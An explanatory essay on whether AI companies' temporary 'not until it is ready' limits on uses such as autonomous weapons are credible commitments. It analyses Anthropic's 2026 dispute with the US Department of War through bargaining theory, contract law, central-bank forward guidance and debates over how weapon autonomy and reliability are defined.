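# Are "Not Until It Is Ready" Limits on AI Use Credible Commitments?

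## What a "not until it is ready" restriction says

Companies that build large AI models set rules on what their customers may do with them. Most of these rules have no end date. A ban on using a chatbot to sell illegal drugs, for example, does not lapse when the chatbot improves. Other rules are temporary. The company refuses a use because the technology is not yet good enough, but may allow it later. Such a refusal is a capability-contingent red line, and the standard the technology must meet before the refusal ends is its readiness condition. Governments, customers and the public have to judge how far they can rely on such a refusal, since the company may later have strong reasons to drop it.

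### The two refusals of February 2026

The leading case comes from a contract dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use", which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude models were already in use across the department for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but he refused to allow two other uses.

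One refused use was mass domestic surveillance, which Amodei called "incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble these scattered records into a picture of any person's life. By this reasoning, a better model makes surveillance more dangerous, so technical progress is no reason to lift the refusal.

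The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Amodei did not object to them in principle. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. As a separate reason, he wrote that the weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today".

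The weapons refusal therefore has two readiness conditions, a technical one about how the model performs and an institutional one about who controls it. In the statement, "guardrails" could be read as more engineering, because Amodei used the word after comparing machines with the judgement of trained soldiers. He was clearer the next day, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said Anthropic was "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons" and treated reliability and oversight as separate problems. Reliability meant not shooting a civilian or a friendly soldier. For oversight, he imagined an army of 10 million drones under one person or a small group, and asked "who is holding the button and who can say no". Even if those drones never hit the wrong target, they would still fail on oversight. Anthropic's engineers can work on reliability,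 but they cannot write the rules of military command, so part of the condition is outside the company's control.

Amodei had made much the same distinction in an essay the month before. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he listed fully autonomous weapon swarms among four technologies that autocracies could use for oppression, but drew an absolute line only at domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda.

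Anthropic's lawyers were less careful in the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the lawsuit that the company brought against the department and other agencies on 9 March. They wrote of its "judgment that Claude cannot safely or reliably be used" for either purpose. Taken literally, that makes the surveillance refusal depend on readiness too, although they also argued from civil liberties. Defending a moral refusal on technical grounds carries some risk, because once the technical fault is gone, the customer can fairly ask why the refusal remains.

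### The parts of such a limit

An outsider can check a capability-contingent red line only if six things are clear: the use refused, the readiness condition, the decider (the person or body that judges whether the technology meets the condition), the evidence the decider uses, the default while people disagree, and the consequence of a breach. The table fills these in for the weapons line.

| Part | Statement of 26 February 2026 | Anthropic's later words |
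|---|---|---|
| Use refused | Weapons that take humans out of the loop "entirely" | To CBS News: weapons that fire "without any human involvement" |
| Readiness condition | Reliable "enough", with "proper guardrails"; no measure of either | Still no measure; oversight now means accountability for the use of force |
| Decider | Blank | To CBS News: Anthropic for now, Congress in the long run |
| Evidence | Blank | In court, from Anthropic: nobody has trained or tested Claude for this use |
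| Default during a dispute | Implied: the refusal stands | The refusal stands until Congress acts |
| Consequence of a breach | Blank | In court, from Anthropic: no special power to oversee what the government does |

The refused use is the best-specified part of the restriction, but even it is not precisely defined. Suppose an officer approves an area and a two-hour window, and the weapon then picks its own targets within them. No human decides on each attack, yet it would be odd to say that humans are out of the loop "entirely". Amodei expressly allowed partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, so the scope of the restriction depends largely on where "partially" ends.

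The "decider" blank matters more, because the same wording can commit the parties to different things depending on who applies it. Amodei told CBS News that during the final negotiations the department sent wording that seemed to accept his terms but carried qualifiers such as "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate". That clause would have let the department end the limit whenever it chose. The interviewer said the department's position was that it had agreed to both restrictions in principle. Amodei wanted Anthropic to decide until Congress legislates, calling it "a good judge of what our models can do reliably". A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he narrowed the claim, saying that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belonged to the military. Emails between the two sides became public that summer, and Constantin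 (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, interpreted the whole dispute as one over who decides.

The case that Claude is not ready rests on general facts about language models. Anthropic told the court that models produce their answers by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give two different responses, and that they sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. These are good reasons to doubt a weapon that uses Claude, but without results from testing one, it is hard to say how far short Claude falls or what would close the gap. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reported a joint letter in which dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google, both competitors of Anthropic, told the court that existing systems cannot "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". The letter supports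 the refusal as of March 2026 but gives no standard for ending it. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on prototypes "in a sandbox", which might have produced the missing evidence, but by Amodei's account the department was not interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the start.

The default determines which side is hurt by delay. Amodei wrote that the two uses had never been part of Anthropic's contracts and should not be added now, so the customer goes without them while the parties argue. Under "any lawful use", delay hurts the side that wants the restriction, because the customer may go ahead until a law forbids the use.

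Either side could breach the restriction. The customer might put Claude into a weapon despite the contract, or Anthropic might lift the limit before the technology meets the condition. Amodei attached no penalty to either. He did promise that Anthropic would not "knowingly" provide a product that endangers soldiers and civilians, but that word narrows the promise somewhat, because Anthropic says it has no special ability to watch what the government does with its product.

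### Two related kinds of limit

The if-then commitment, familiar to readers who follow AI policy, is a different conditional promise. A developer promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not in place. Karnofsky (2024) explained the idea for newcomers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He had helped with its early development, and he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

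In Karnofsky's worked example, the trigger, or "tripwire", is a model that can coach a malicious person without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He suggests counting more than 10 percent as substantial, and pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. If a model can do that, the developer may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must neither release nor keep the model.

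As a model becomes more capable, an if-then commitment adds to the developer's duties, while a readiness condition removes one. A developer in a hurry would therefore like to find its model weak under an if-then commitment and good under a readiness condition. Finding that the model is good also helps the developer sell it.

Testing for readiness also differs from testing for dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky explains that most current tests for dangerous capabilities are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on biology questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser on bioweapons, so an easy test can give some assurance that the model is still far from the tripwire. Passing an easy test does not give similar assurance of readiness, because a model that recognizes targets in the test may still fail in smoke or against an enemy who is trying to fool it. An if-then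 commitment is also safer if its duties start early, when tests suggest that the capability is near, whereas a readiness condition is safer if the limit is lifted late.

Karnofsky wrote that in the long run one should not expect voluntary promises "to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities", so he looked to outside auditors and eventually regulation to make if-then commitments hold. He also described an "escape clause" that lets a developer stop complying if a rival that ignores the rules is close to building more capable models. Amodei's limit on weapons has no such clause, but he told CBS News that he was concerned "we may need to keep up" with adversaries on autonomous weapons. That is a reason to lift the limit regardless of whether the weapons work.

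In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is closer to the weapons line. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so "safely and controllably" and the idea has "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the page showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

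This too pairs a technical condition with a social one, but the signatories give the judgement to scientists at large and the public rather than to the companies that want to build the technology. They do not explain who would count the scientists, or what share of the public amounts to strong support, so a government that enacted the ban would have to settle both. The signatories are also asking for a rule that would bind others, whereas Amodei was announcing what his own company would refuse to sell. His promise therefore raises a question that a petition does not, which is why anyone should believe the company will keep it.

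### What makes a promise believable

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard answer in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), using the example of a man buying a house. The house is worth $20,000 to him and he would like to pay $16,000. He can announce that he will go no higher, but the seller has no reason to believe him, because she knows he would still gain $2,000 by paying $18,000.

Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $18,000 would then leave him $3,000 worse off than walking away, and paying even one dollar over $16,000 would leave him about $1,000 worse off. Once the seller has seen the bet, she has to choose between $16,000 and no sale, so the buyer has gained by giving up some of his freedom.

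That is a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to expect the promisor to keep, because breaking it is impossible or would leave the promisor worse off. The promisor's sincerity does not make a promise credible. Even if the buyer was sincere before the bet, the seller would have been right to doubt him. Schelling noted, however, that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, so a commitment also depends on how easily the people who hold it can be paid or persuaded to release the promisor.

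Companies seldom make bets of this kind. They can publicly stake their reputation, which Schelling thought a powerful means of commitment and sometimes the only one. This works only if the audience learns both what the company promised and what it then did: "if the outcome is inherently not observable, the device is unavailable". The audience can easily learn what the weapons line promises, since Amodei published it, but learning whether the company keeps to it is harder because outsiders cannot see what a model does on a classified military network.

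Schelling also gave an example of a promise that nobody could check, in a plan that he said "suffered from implausibility". In 1950 the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that European countries with sound policies would get more aid and the others less. It had not yet set the base amounts, and setting them would take judgement, so no one could later tell whether any country had received a bonus or a penalty.

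A readiness condition has the same weakness, as a small change to the house example shows. Suppose the buyer had bet that he would pay no more than "a fair price". He could then pay $19,000, declare the price fair, and keep his $5,000 without openly breaking his word, even though the penalty is as large as before. Schelling remarked that a negotiator who wants to give way looks for such a "rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment".

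A capability-contingent red line can fail in two ways. A company may lack resolve and give in when a customer threatens it or offers enough money, even though everyone agrees that the technology is not ready. Or it may apply the condition dishonestly or carelessly and announce that the technology is ready when it is not. A company that simply dislikes weapons work could also make the opposite error and keep raising the standard, so that a limit it presented as temporary never ends.

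Penalties and public pledges mostly strengthen a company's resolve to keep a restriction. They do much less to ensure that it applies the condition honestly, and may even make that less likely, because a company that doesn't want to be seen backing down has more reason to conclude that the condition has been met. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026, under threat of serious penalties, is evidence of resolve. But by the company's own account, Claude was nowhere near reliable enough at the time, so readiness was not a close question. The refusal therefore can't show how the company would judge a model that came near the standard when a large contract depended on the answer.

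## Whether anything has been promised

A company that refuses a use "until it is ready" may be making a promise, describing its present policy, or forecasting what it will probably do later. If it only described a policy or made a forecast, it can change course without breaking its word, though it may disappoint people.

### What "not until" leaves open

Strictly, "no use before readiness" makes readiness necessary for use but not sufficient, so the company remains free to refuse a technology that works. Similarly, a landlord who tells a tenant that she may not keep a dog until someone mends the garden fence could still refuse afterwards because of the noise. But the tenant will expect permission once she mends the fence, and listeners usually infer "use after readiness" in the same way. They assume that unreadiness was the only objection, since someone with other objections would normally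 have mentioned them.

One online commenter took Anthropic's February statement to mean that the company will be happy to power weapons with no human in the loop once AI is reliable enough. The commenter worried that some of Anthropic's employees and outside supporters had not noticed this.

There is good evidence for the commenter's reading. Amodei did not object to such weapons in principle, and he offered to help the department make the systems more reliable, which would be odd if Anthropic meant to refuse forever. But the reading leaves out his other condition, oversight, and he never promised to supply anything once both conditions are met. His one pledge of future supply was that Claude would remain available to the department "for as long as required", and it covered only the terms Anthropic had proposed, which excluded both disputed uses. The reading is therefore a reasonable forecast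 of what Anthropic would do, provided that oversight is also in place, but the department could not claim it as an obligation.

The refusal is also less of a promise than it looks. Amodei wrote that the two uses should not be part of the contracts "now", and that the department's threats did not change Anthropic's position. Both remarks are about the present. His promise not to "knowingly" endanger soldiers and civilians covers the future, but it has no end date and does not mention autonomy. If Anthropic came to believe that a weapon was safe, it could sell the weapon without breaking this promise as worded. Amodei never wrote "not until", and readers infer it from his present refusal and the reasons he gave for it.

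### How courts tell promises from conditions

Courts often have to separate promises from looser talk, and their rules are useful here even where nobody is likely to sue. American lawyers often start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of case law, which judges cite but need not follow. It defines a promise as an expression of intention to act or refrain from acting in a specified way, made in a way that lets the other person fairly understand "that a commitment has been made" (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Introduction*).

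Whether someone has made a promise depends on how a reasonable person would understand their words. The course materials in Davis (2017), *Contracts in United States Common Law*, include the example of a man who signs a contract to buy an apartment, believing that he is only reserving it. If the law looks at conduct rather than private intention, he has bought it.

A condition is an uncertain event that must happen before a party has to perform. The leading New York case is *Oppenheimer & Co. v. Oppenheim, Appel, Dixon & Co.* (1995), which Open Casebook's *Breach* reprints with the Restatement's rules. Oppenheimer wanted to sublet a floor of a Manhattan office building. The two firms agreed that there would be no sublease "unless and until" Oppenheimer delivered the landlord's written consent to some building work by a deadline, which they later moved to 25 February 1987. On that day Oppenheimer's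 lawyer telephoned to say that the landlord had consented, but the document arrived 23 days late. A jury decided this was close enough and awarded Oppenheimer $1.2 million. New York's highest court threw out the award because a condition that the parties have expressly agreed to must be met exactly.

A readiness condition in a contract could be just as strict, so a model that almost met the standard would not satisfy it. But under the Restatement, a person does not commit a breach merely because a condition fails, unless that person had a duty to make it happen. So no one breaks a contract merely because AI never becomes reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A condition also has to qualify an existing duty. If Anthropic has never agreed to supply such weapons, it is in the same position as the landlord with the broken fence, and AI becoming ready would not oblige it to do anything.

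### Illusory promises and satisfaction clauses

Lawyers call a statement an illusory promise if it has the form of a promise but commits the speaker to nothing. The treatise writer Arthur Corbin gave the example of a promise to do something "if I want to when the time arrives", which Justice Chin quoted in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). A court will not count an illusory promise as something given in return for the other side's promise, so it cannot support a contract.

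A readiness condition seems open to the same objection. If Anthropic alone judges whether Claude is reliable enough, it may appear to be promising to refuse only for as long as it likes. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958). Peter Mattei, a developer who was planning a shopping center, agreed to buy the neighboring plot from Amelia Hopper for $57,500. He put down $1,000 and had 120 days to complete the purchase, which was subject to a real estate company obtaining leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". Hopper pulled out before the 120 days had passed. She argued, and the trial court agreed, that Mattei's promise was illusory because he could escape by saying that no lease satisfied him, and that she therefore owed him nothing.

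The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Mattei had to judge the leases in good faith, so he could withdraw if he honestly thought they were poor, but not because he had found a cheaper plot. That limit was enough to make his promise a real one. By the same reasoning, a contract that let Anthropic decide when Claude was ready would also contain a real promise. Anthropic would have to judge the weapon honestly, and it could not withhold approval just because it had fallen out with the department.

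How closely a court examines the decision depends on what the party has to judge. Spence distinguished clauses about commercial quality, operative fitness or mechanical utility, where the court asks whether a reasonable person would be satisfied, from clauses about taste or judgement, where it asks only whether the party was honest. Spence treated the leases as a matter of judgement because a good lease depends on many things, including its length, the rent, and the tenant's finances and type of business.

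The subject is not always obvious, as Posner's opinion in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc.* (1983) illustrates. A subcontractor put aluminum walls on a Chevrolet plant in Muncie, Indiana. The finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle, so General Motors rejected the walls, and the main contractor withheld the last $23,000. The contract made the owner's decision final on "artistic effect", but the federal appeals court upheld an instruction telling the jury to ask whether a reasonable owner would have been satisfied. Posner thought that the parties to a contract for a factory wall would have wanted an objective test if they had foreseen the dispute. The buyer of a portrait, by contrast, wants a picture that he likes himself, whatever a jury would think of it. Posner added that the court would have respected General Motors' right to reject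 the walls on private taste if the parties had really meant to grant it.

A court would probably treat Amodei's two conditions differently. Whether a weapon hits the right targets is a matter of operative fitness, so the court would ask what a reasonable person evaluating the weapon would conclude, if there was enough evidence to tell. Whether the chain of command provides proper oversight is more like the shopping-center leases, and the court might accept any honest answer. The parties could change either result by stating the standard in the contract.

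They could also name an outsider to decide. Under the Restatement, if payment for repairs depends on an architect's certificate, the architect's honest refusal stands even when other experts disagree, unless the architect did not properly inspect the work or made a gross mistake about the facts. In that case, the court asks whether the architect should reasonably have been satisfied.

A vague condition can weaken a promise even when the promise is not illusory. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if their jobs disappeared. The policy would last "so long as" no change materially affected the company's business plan. In 1991 the company announced that the policy would end the following April. When former managers sued, the company chose not to argue that any such change had occurred. The California Supreme Court still ruled for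 the company by four votes to three. Justice Chin, writing for the majority, reasoned that the condition could not be reasonably measured, so the policy had no definite duration. The company could therefore end it after a reasonable time, on reasonable notice, if it did not interfere with vested benefits.

Chief Justice George dissented. He pointed out that Pacific Bell, in explaining the policy, had said the condition was "not intended to be an 'easy out'", and that the company itself had never called it unmeasurable.

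"Reliable enough" is at least as hard to measure as a material change to a business plan. If a court treated the weapons line as a standing policy of this kind, Anthropic might be able to end it by giving notice, even while admitting that the technology was still not ready. The ruling concerned policies that an employer writes alone, so a court could well treat a negotiated contract differently. A measurable condition would also help, since Chin accepted that a contract lasting until a war ends has a definite duration.

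The Restatement also has a rule for parties who keep their own conditions from being met. Suppose a man agrees to buy a house if a bank approves his mortgage, then makes no reasonable effort to get the approval. If the bank turns him down, he cannot refuse to buy on that ground. The seller does not have to prove that the bank would otherwise have approved the mortgage, but the buyer is excused if he proves that it would have refused anyway. The rule rests on a general duty of good faith, which the California Supreme Court described in *Bleecher v. Conte* as an implied promise in every contract not to injure the other side's right to the benefits of the agreement.

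An AI company could keep a readiness condition from being met by not running the tests. If Anthropic had agreed to supply autonomous weapons once Claude was reliable, it could not escape that obligation by refusing to find out whether Claude was reliable, though its offer of joint research would give it some defense. But the rule applies only when the failure to cooperate breaches a duty. A company that never agreed to supply the weapons has no duty to help make them ready.

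### Who could sue

How much of this law applies to the weapons line depends on whether Anthropic puts it in a public statement, a usage policy, or a contract with the department.

The public statement of February 2026 is almost certainly not a contract. Under the rules that Davis collects, a contract normally needs an exchange that both sides agree to, and terms clear enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them. Nobody gave Anthropic anything in return for the statement, and "reliable enough" is too vague for a judge to apply easily. Anthropic could not escape a contract merely by saying that it never intended to be legally bound, because the law does not require that intention.

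Someone who acted on the statement might instead claim promissory estoppel, which allows a court to enforce a promise made without a bargain. The promisor must have had reason to expect others to act on the promise, they must have done so substantially, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because Anthropic refused weapons work might try this argument.

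Steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, had a stronger case but lost. *Local 1330, United Steel Workers of America v. United States Steel Corporation* (Edwards, 1980) recounts how managers told them, on a company telephone line and in the press, that two old mills could keep running only if they made a profit. The managers asked for the workers' help, productivity improved, and some company statements began to call the plants profitable again. U.S. Steel then decided to close them, eliminating 3,500 jobs. The trial judge found that the company had made no enforceable promise and that clear evidence supported its claim that the plants were unprofitable. The workers' reliance argument failed on appeal too. They had acted on public assurances with a condition attached, and the company was best placed to say whether the condition held. Anyone who relies on the weapons line is in much the same position.

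Consumer-protection law could help in some cases. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce, and the commission has used it against companies that broke published privacy promises. If Anthropic advertised its refusal while quietly selling Claude for autonomous weapons, the commission could argue that it was deceiving its customers. Private citizens cannot sue under that act, though some state laws let customers sue if they have lost money. But these laws are about misleading people, and a company that sincerely announced one policy and later openly replaced it would probably not have misled anyone.

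A usage policy, which customers usually accept as part of their terms of service, mainly protects the company. If a customer breaks a rule against autonomous weapons, the company can cut off the service or sue. If the company deletes the rule, customers who wanted it would struggle to show that the company had promised them to keep it. Even if they could, a court that followed *Asmus* might decide that the company owed them only reasonable notice of the change.

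A contract clause can give both sides rights to enforce. Anthropic could sue if the department used Claude in a forbidden weapon. If the clause also allowed that use once Anthropic was satisfied with the technology, the department could sue over a dishonest refusal, and perhaps over an unreasonable one. Federal law would govern the contract, so the state cases are only a guide, although federal judges also draw on the Restatement. Amodei said the two uses were "never" included in the existing contracts, which leaves some doubt about whether the contracts forbade them or did not mention them.

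Even a good contract clause has a gap, because neither party would have much reason to sue if Anthropic wrongly declared Claude ready. The department would be getting what it wanted. In *Mattei v. Hopper* the worry was the opposite, that the buyer might pretend to be dissatisfied, but then the seller could take him to court. Here the soldiers and civilians whom the weapon endangered would have a grievance, but they are not parties to the contract. Courts sometimes let outsiders enforce a promise made for their benefit, but only if the parties intended this, and the parties to a weapons contract could easily write that they did not.

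### Delphic and Odyssean statements

Central banks often announce where they expect interest rates to go, which economists call forward guidance. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) divides these announcements into Delphic guidance, which only forecasts, and Odyssean guidance, which publicly commits the bank to a future action. The distinction also works for statements with no legal force. The names come from the oracle at Delphi and from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them.

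After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve had cut its main interest rate almost to zero. It could still encourage spending by promising to keep the rate low for longer than usual, even after the economy had recovered, but by then it would want to raise the rate. *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance* (Campbell and colleagues, 2012 conference draft) therefore defined Odyssean guidance as a public commitment to depart from the bank's usual policy rule. It warned that circumstances would tempt the bank to break such promises "precisely because the policy rule describes its preferred behavior". A bank that expects to keep rates low because the economy will be weak is only forecasting that it will follow its usual rule.

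Audiences can confuse the two. When the Federal Reserve signaled lower rates, private forecasters sometimes became gloomier about the economy, though lower rates ought to help it. In *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017) attributed these reactions entirely to Delphic guidance, which suggests that forecasters took the announcements as bad news about the economy. The researchers also found that Odyssean guidance seems to have raised economic activity from late 2011, so such a commitment can work.

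A statement is Odyssean if it could make the speaker do something they no longer wanted to do. Anthropic says it does not want to sell unreliable weapons. As long as that is true, its limit on weapons only describes what it already prefers, so the limit is Delphic. It would be Odyssean only if something held Anthropic to the refusal when it wanted to sell and the technology was still not ready.

A Delphic statement can still be informative. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that carry no direct penalty and bind nobody. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that a listener can learn something from cheap talk if the speaker's interests are not too far from the listener's. Suppose a model's reliability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the company knows the figure. The customer wants their reliance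 on the model to equal its reliability, while the company wants that reliance to be 0.1 higher. The customer cannot believe an exact figure, because the company would always exaggerate a little.

The customer can, however, believe the company when it says only whether reliability is above or below 0.3. If the answer is "below", the customer chooses a reliance of 0.15, the midpoint of that range. If it is "above", the customer chooses 0.65. A company whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like the customer to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either answer. A company with a worse model does better by saying "below", and one with a better model does better by saying "above". As the company's bias grows, the dividing line moves down until it reaches zero at a bias of 0.25. At that bias or higher, the customer learns nothing from what the company says.

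By this reasoning, Amodei's remark that today's systems are not reliable enough is fairly believable. A company usually gains by overstating the quality of its product, and Amodei did the opposite. The remark was also risky, since the department had threatened to penalize Anthropic for its refusal. It would be weaker evidence if Anthropic disliked weapons work and wanted a polite excuse. A later announcement that Claude had become ready would deserve less trust than the current remark, because Anthropic could gain a contract by making it.

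The public statement is therefore mostly Delphic. It tells people how Anthropic views its models and how the company is likely to act, but little besides its reputation would hold Anthropic to the refusal if its preferences changed. A usage policy is also Delphic about the company, although it binds customers while it is in force. A contract clause is Odyssean for the department, which gives up a use that it may later want, but only partly Odyssean for Anthropic. The clause could stop Anthropic from withholding approval in bad faith, but it would not prevent the sale if Anthropic came to want it as much as the department did, because the two parties can agree to change their contract.

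## What counts as ready and whether it can be shown

Even a company that wants to keep its word has to know what its refusal covers and when it ends. The weapons line is vague on both points. People can disagree about whether a given weapon is "fully autonomous" and whether the technology has become reliable enough. More testing may help, within limits, to settle disagreements about reliability, but not about autonomy. A customer may put a weapon outside the refusal by keeping a human nominally in charge, even if the technology has not improved.

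### Where "fully autonomous" begins

Amodei's definition depends on humans being out of the loop "entirely". *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, instead defines an "autonomous weapon system" as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, even if an operator watches it and can stop it. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready to switch it off is therefore autonomous under the directive, though by Amodei's definition a human is arguably still in the loop.

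A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has chosen. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A missile that an operator sends against one formation is semi-autonomous even if it steers itself, while a drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

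In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider that Anthropic did everybody a disservice by using the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knows what it means. He said about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, including the Phalanx, a rapid-fire ship's gun that can find and hit incoming missiles by itself. Horowitz naturally prefers the vocabulary he worked on, but anyone who sets a limit on weapons that choose their own targets has to decide whether it covers the Phalanx.

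Horowitz and Kahn argued in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that the dispute between Anthropic and the department was partly about the difference between the two terms. They think people should ask how autonomous a weapon is, since autonomy is a matter of degree. The parties cannot borrow a definition from international law either. A UN group of government experts adopted a report on lethal autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), but Horowitz and Kahn note that the negotiators have agreed only on how to characterize these weapons and have not yet defined them.

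If autonomy is a matter of degree, a weapon that is 99 percent autonomous seems to escape a ban on full autonomy. How serious this objection is depends on what the percentage measures. If it means that a human approves only one of a weapon's 100 attacks, humans are not out of the loop "entirely", so the weapon arguably falls outside Amodei's wording. Anthropic could close this gap by applying the limit to each attack separately, which would cover the 99 attacks that involved no human decision.

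The percentage might instead mean that software does 99 percent of the work on every attack. It finds and identifies the target and recommends the strike, and then a human approves it. A limit that applies to each attack would allow this, and the human's contribution depends on how much time and information they have. *Testing the Limits*, an article by Shoker and Dorsey on AI targeting and the law of war, cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target. At that rate, one soldier could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift.

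People who want to replace the "fully autonomous" line disagree about whether the new one should be stricter or looser. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, recommended dropping terms like "human in the loop" because they falsely imply continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. Nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight, for example. The article proposed emphasizing the human judgment involved in authorizing force before a weapon is deployed. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it would do little to limit autonomy, since somebody authorizes almost every launch.

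In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) object that thresholds such as "full autonomy" leave out most systems that militaries already use or soon will. They instead propose extra oversight for any system that needs machine learning to work, poses risks specific to machine learning, and helps to choose targets or apply force, with or without human supervision. This test would cover a 99 percent autonomous weapon, but it would also cover software that only recommends targets, which Anthropic did not refuse to support.

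Where the model runs may be easier to check than how much a human contributes. Horowitz told Schneider that he was fairly sympathetic to a distinction between models in a distant data center and models on the weapon. Autonomous weapons generally have to work without a data link because the enemy may jam it, so a model that runs only in a data center could not power one. This boundary has a gap too, since it would not exclude a weapon that keeps its link. Horowitz also based the distinction on current technology, and a model that needs a data center today may later fit on a drone.

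### Reliable at what, where and compared with whom

Critics often argue that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians or surrendered soldiers, and that using them would therefore be indiscriminate, which the law of war forbids. The philosophical essay *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon's reliability should be judged for a particular task and user rather than in general. A rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory may jam often in a sandy desert, and less often there if a trained marine keeps it clean. An autonomous system that clears an enemy trench within a short, fixed period might be acceptable without direct supervision, because soldiers shelling the same trench also make no further judgments while firing.

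If this is right, the technology will probably be ready for some uses before others. A model might reliably find warships on the open sea years before it could pick out fighters in a city. But if Anthropic allowed the easier uses as soon as they worked, it would have to trust the department to stay within them, because it has no special way to check. A supplier in that position has some reason to judge readiness by the hardest setting in which the customer might use the weapon.

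A system's surroundings can greatly change how often the people it flags are civilians, even when its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 99 percent of combatants and 99 percent of civilians, and a military uses it in a district of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants. The classifier correctly flags 99 of the combatants, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 9,900 civilians, another 99 people. Half of the people it flags are therefore civilians. The table shows the results for districts with more or fewer combatants.

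| Combatants among 10,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

The developer could truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy in every row. The classifier would have to be right about civilians 99.99 percent of the time to flag only one civilian for every 99 combatants in the third district.

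Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable to help humans choose targets. The two uses often differ only by a human reviewer, and people tend to trust software more than they should (automation bias). In the same example, a reviewer with plenty of time and separate intelligence might catch 90 of the 99 wrongly flagged civilians, while a hurried reviewer might catch only nine. Khlaaf's inference is therefore sound when review is hurried, but much weaker when it is careful. In drawing his line, Amodei assumed that human review helps, but he gave no evidence of how much.

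Shoker and Dorsey want militaries to test the whole arrangement in which a model is used, including the operators, the chain of command and the speed of work. A model that does acceptably on a fixed set of questions may do much worse when people have to process thousands of its outputs quickly. They would also require states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, so that the public does not have to prove harm afterwards.

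A standard also has to specify what the weapon is compared with. Flagging 99 civilians for attack is terrible if a foot patrol would have mistaken five for combatants, but it may be better than an artillery barrage. Horowitz said that autonomous weapons are ready when they are as good as or better than existing weapons. This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't specify which existing weapon to use for comparison or account for how often the new one is used. If a new weapon makes half as many mistakes per attack but is cheap enough to use ten times as often, it makes five times as many mistakes in total.

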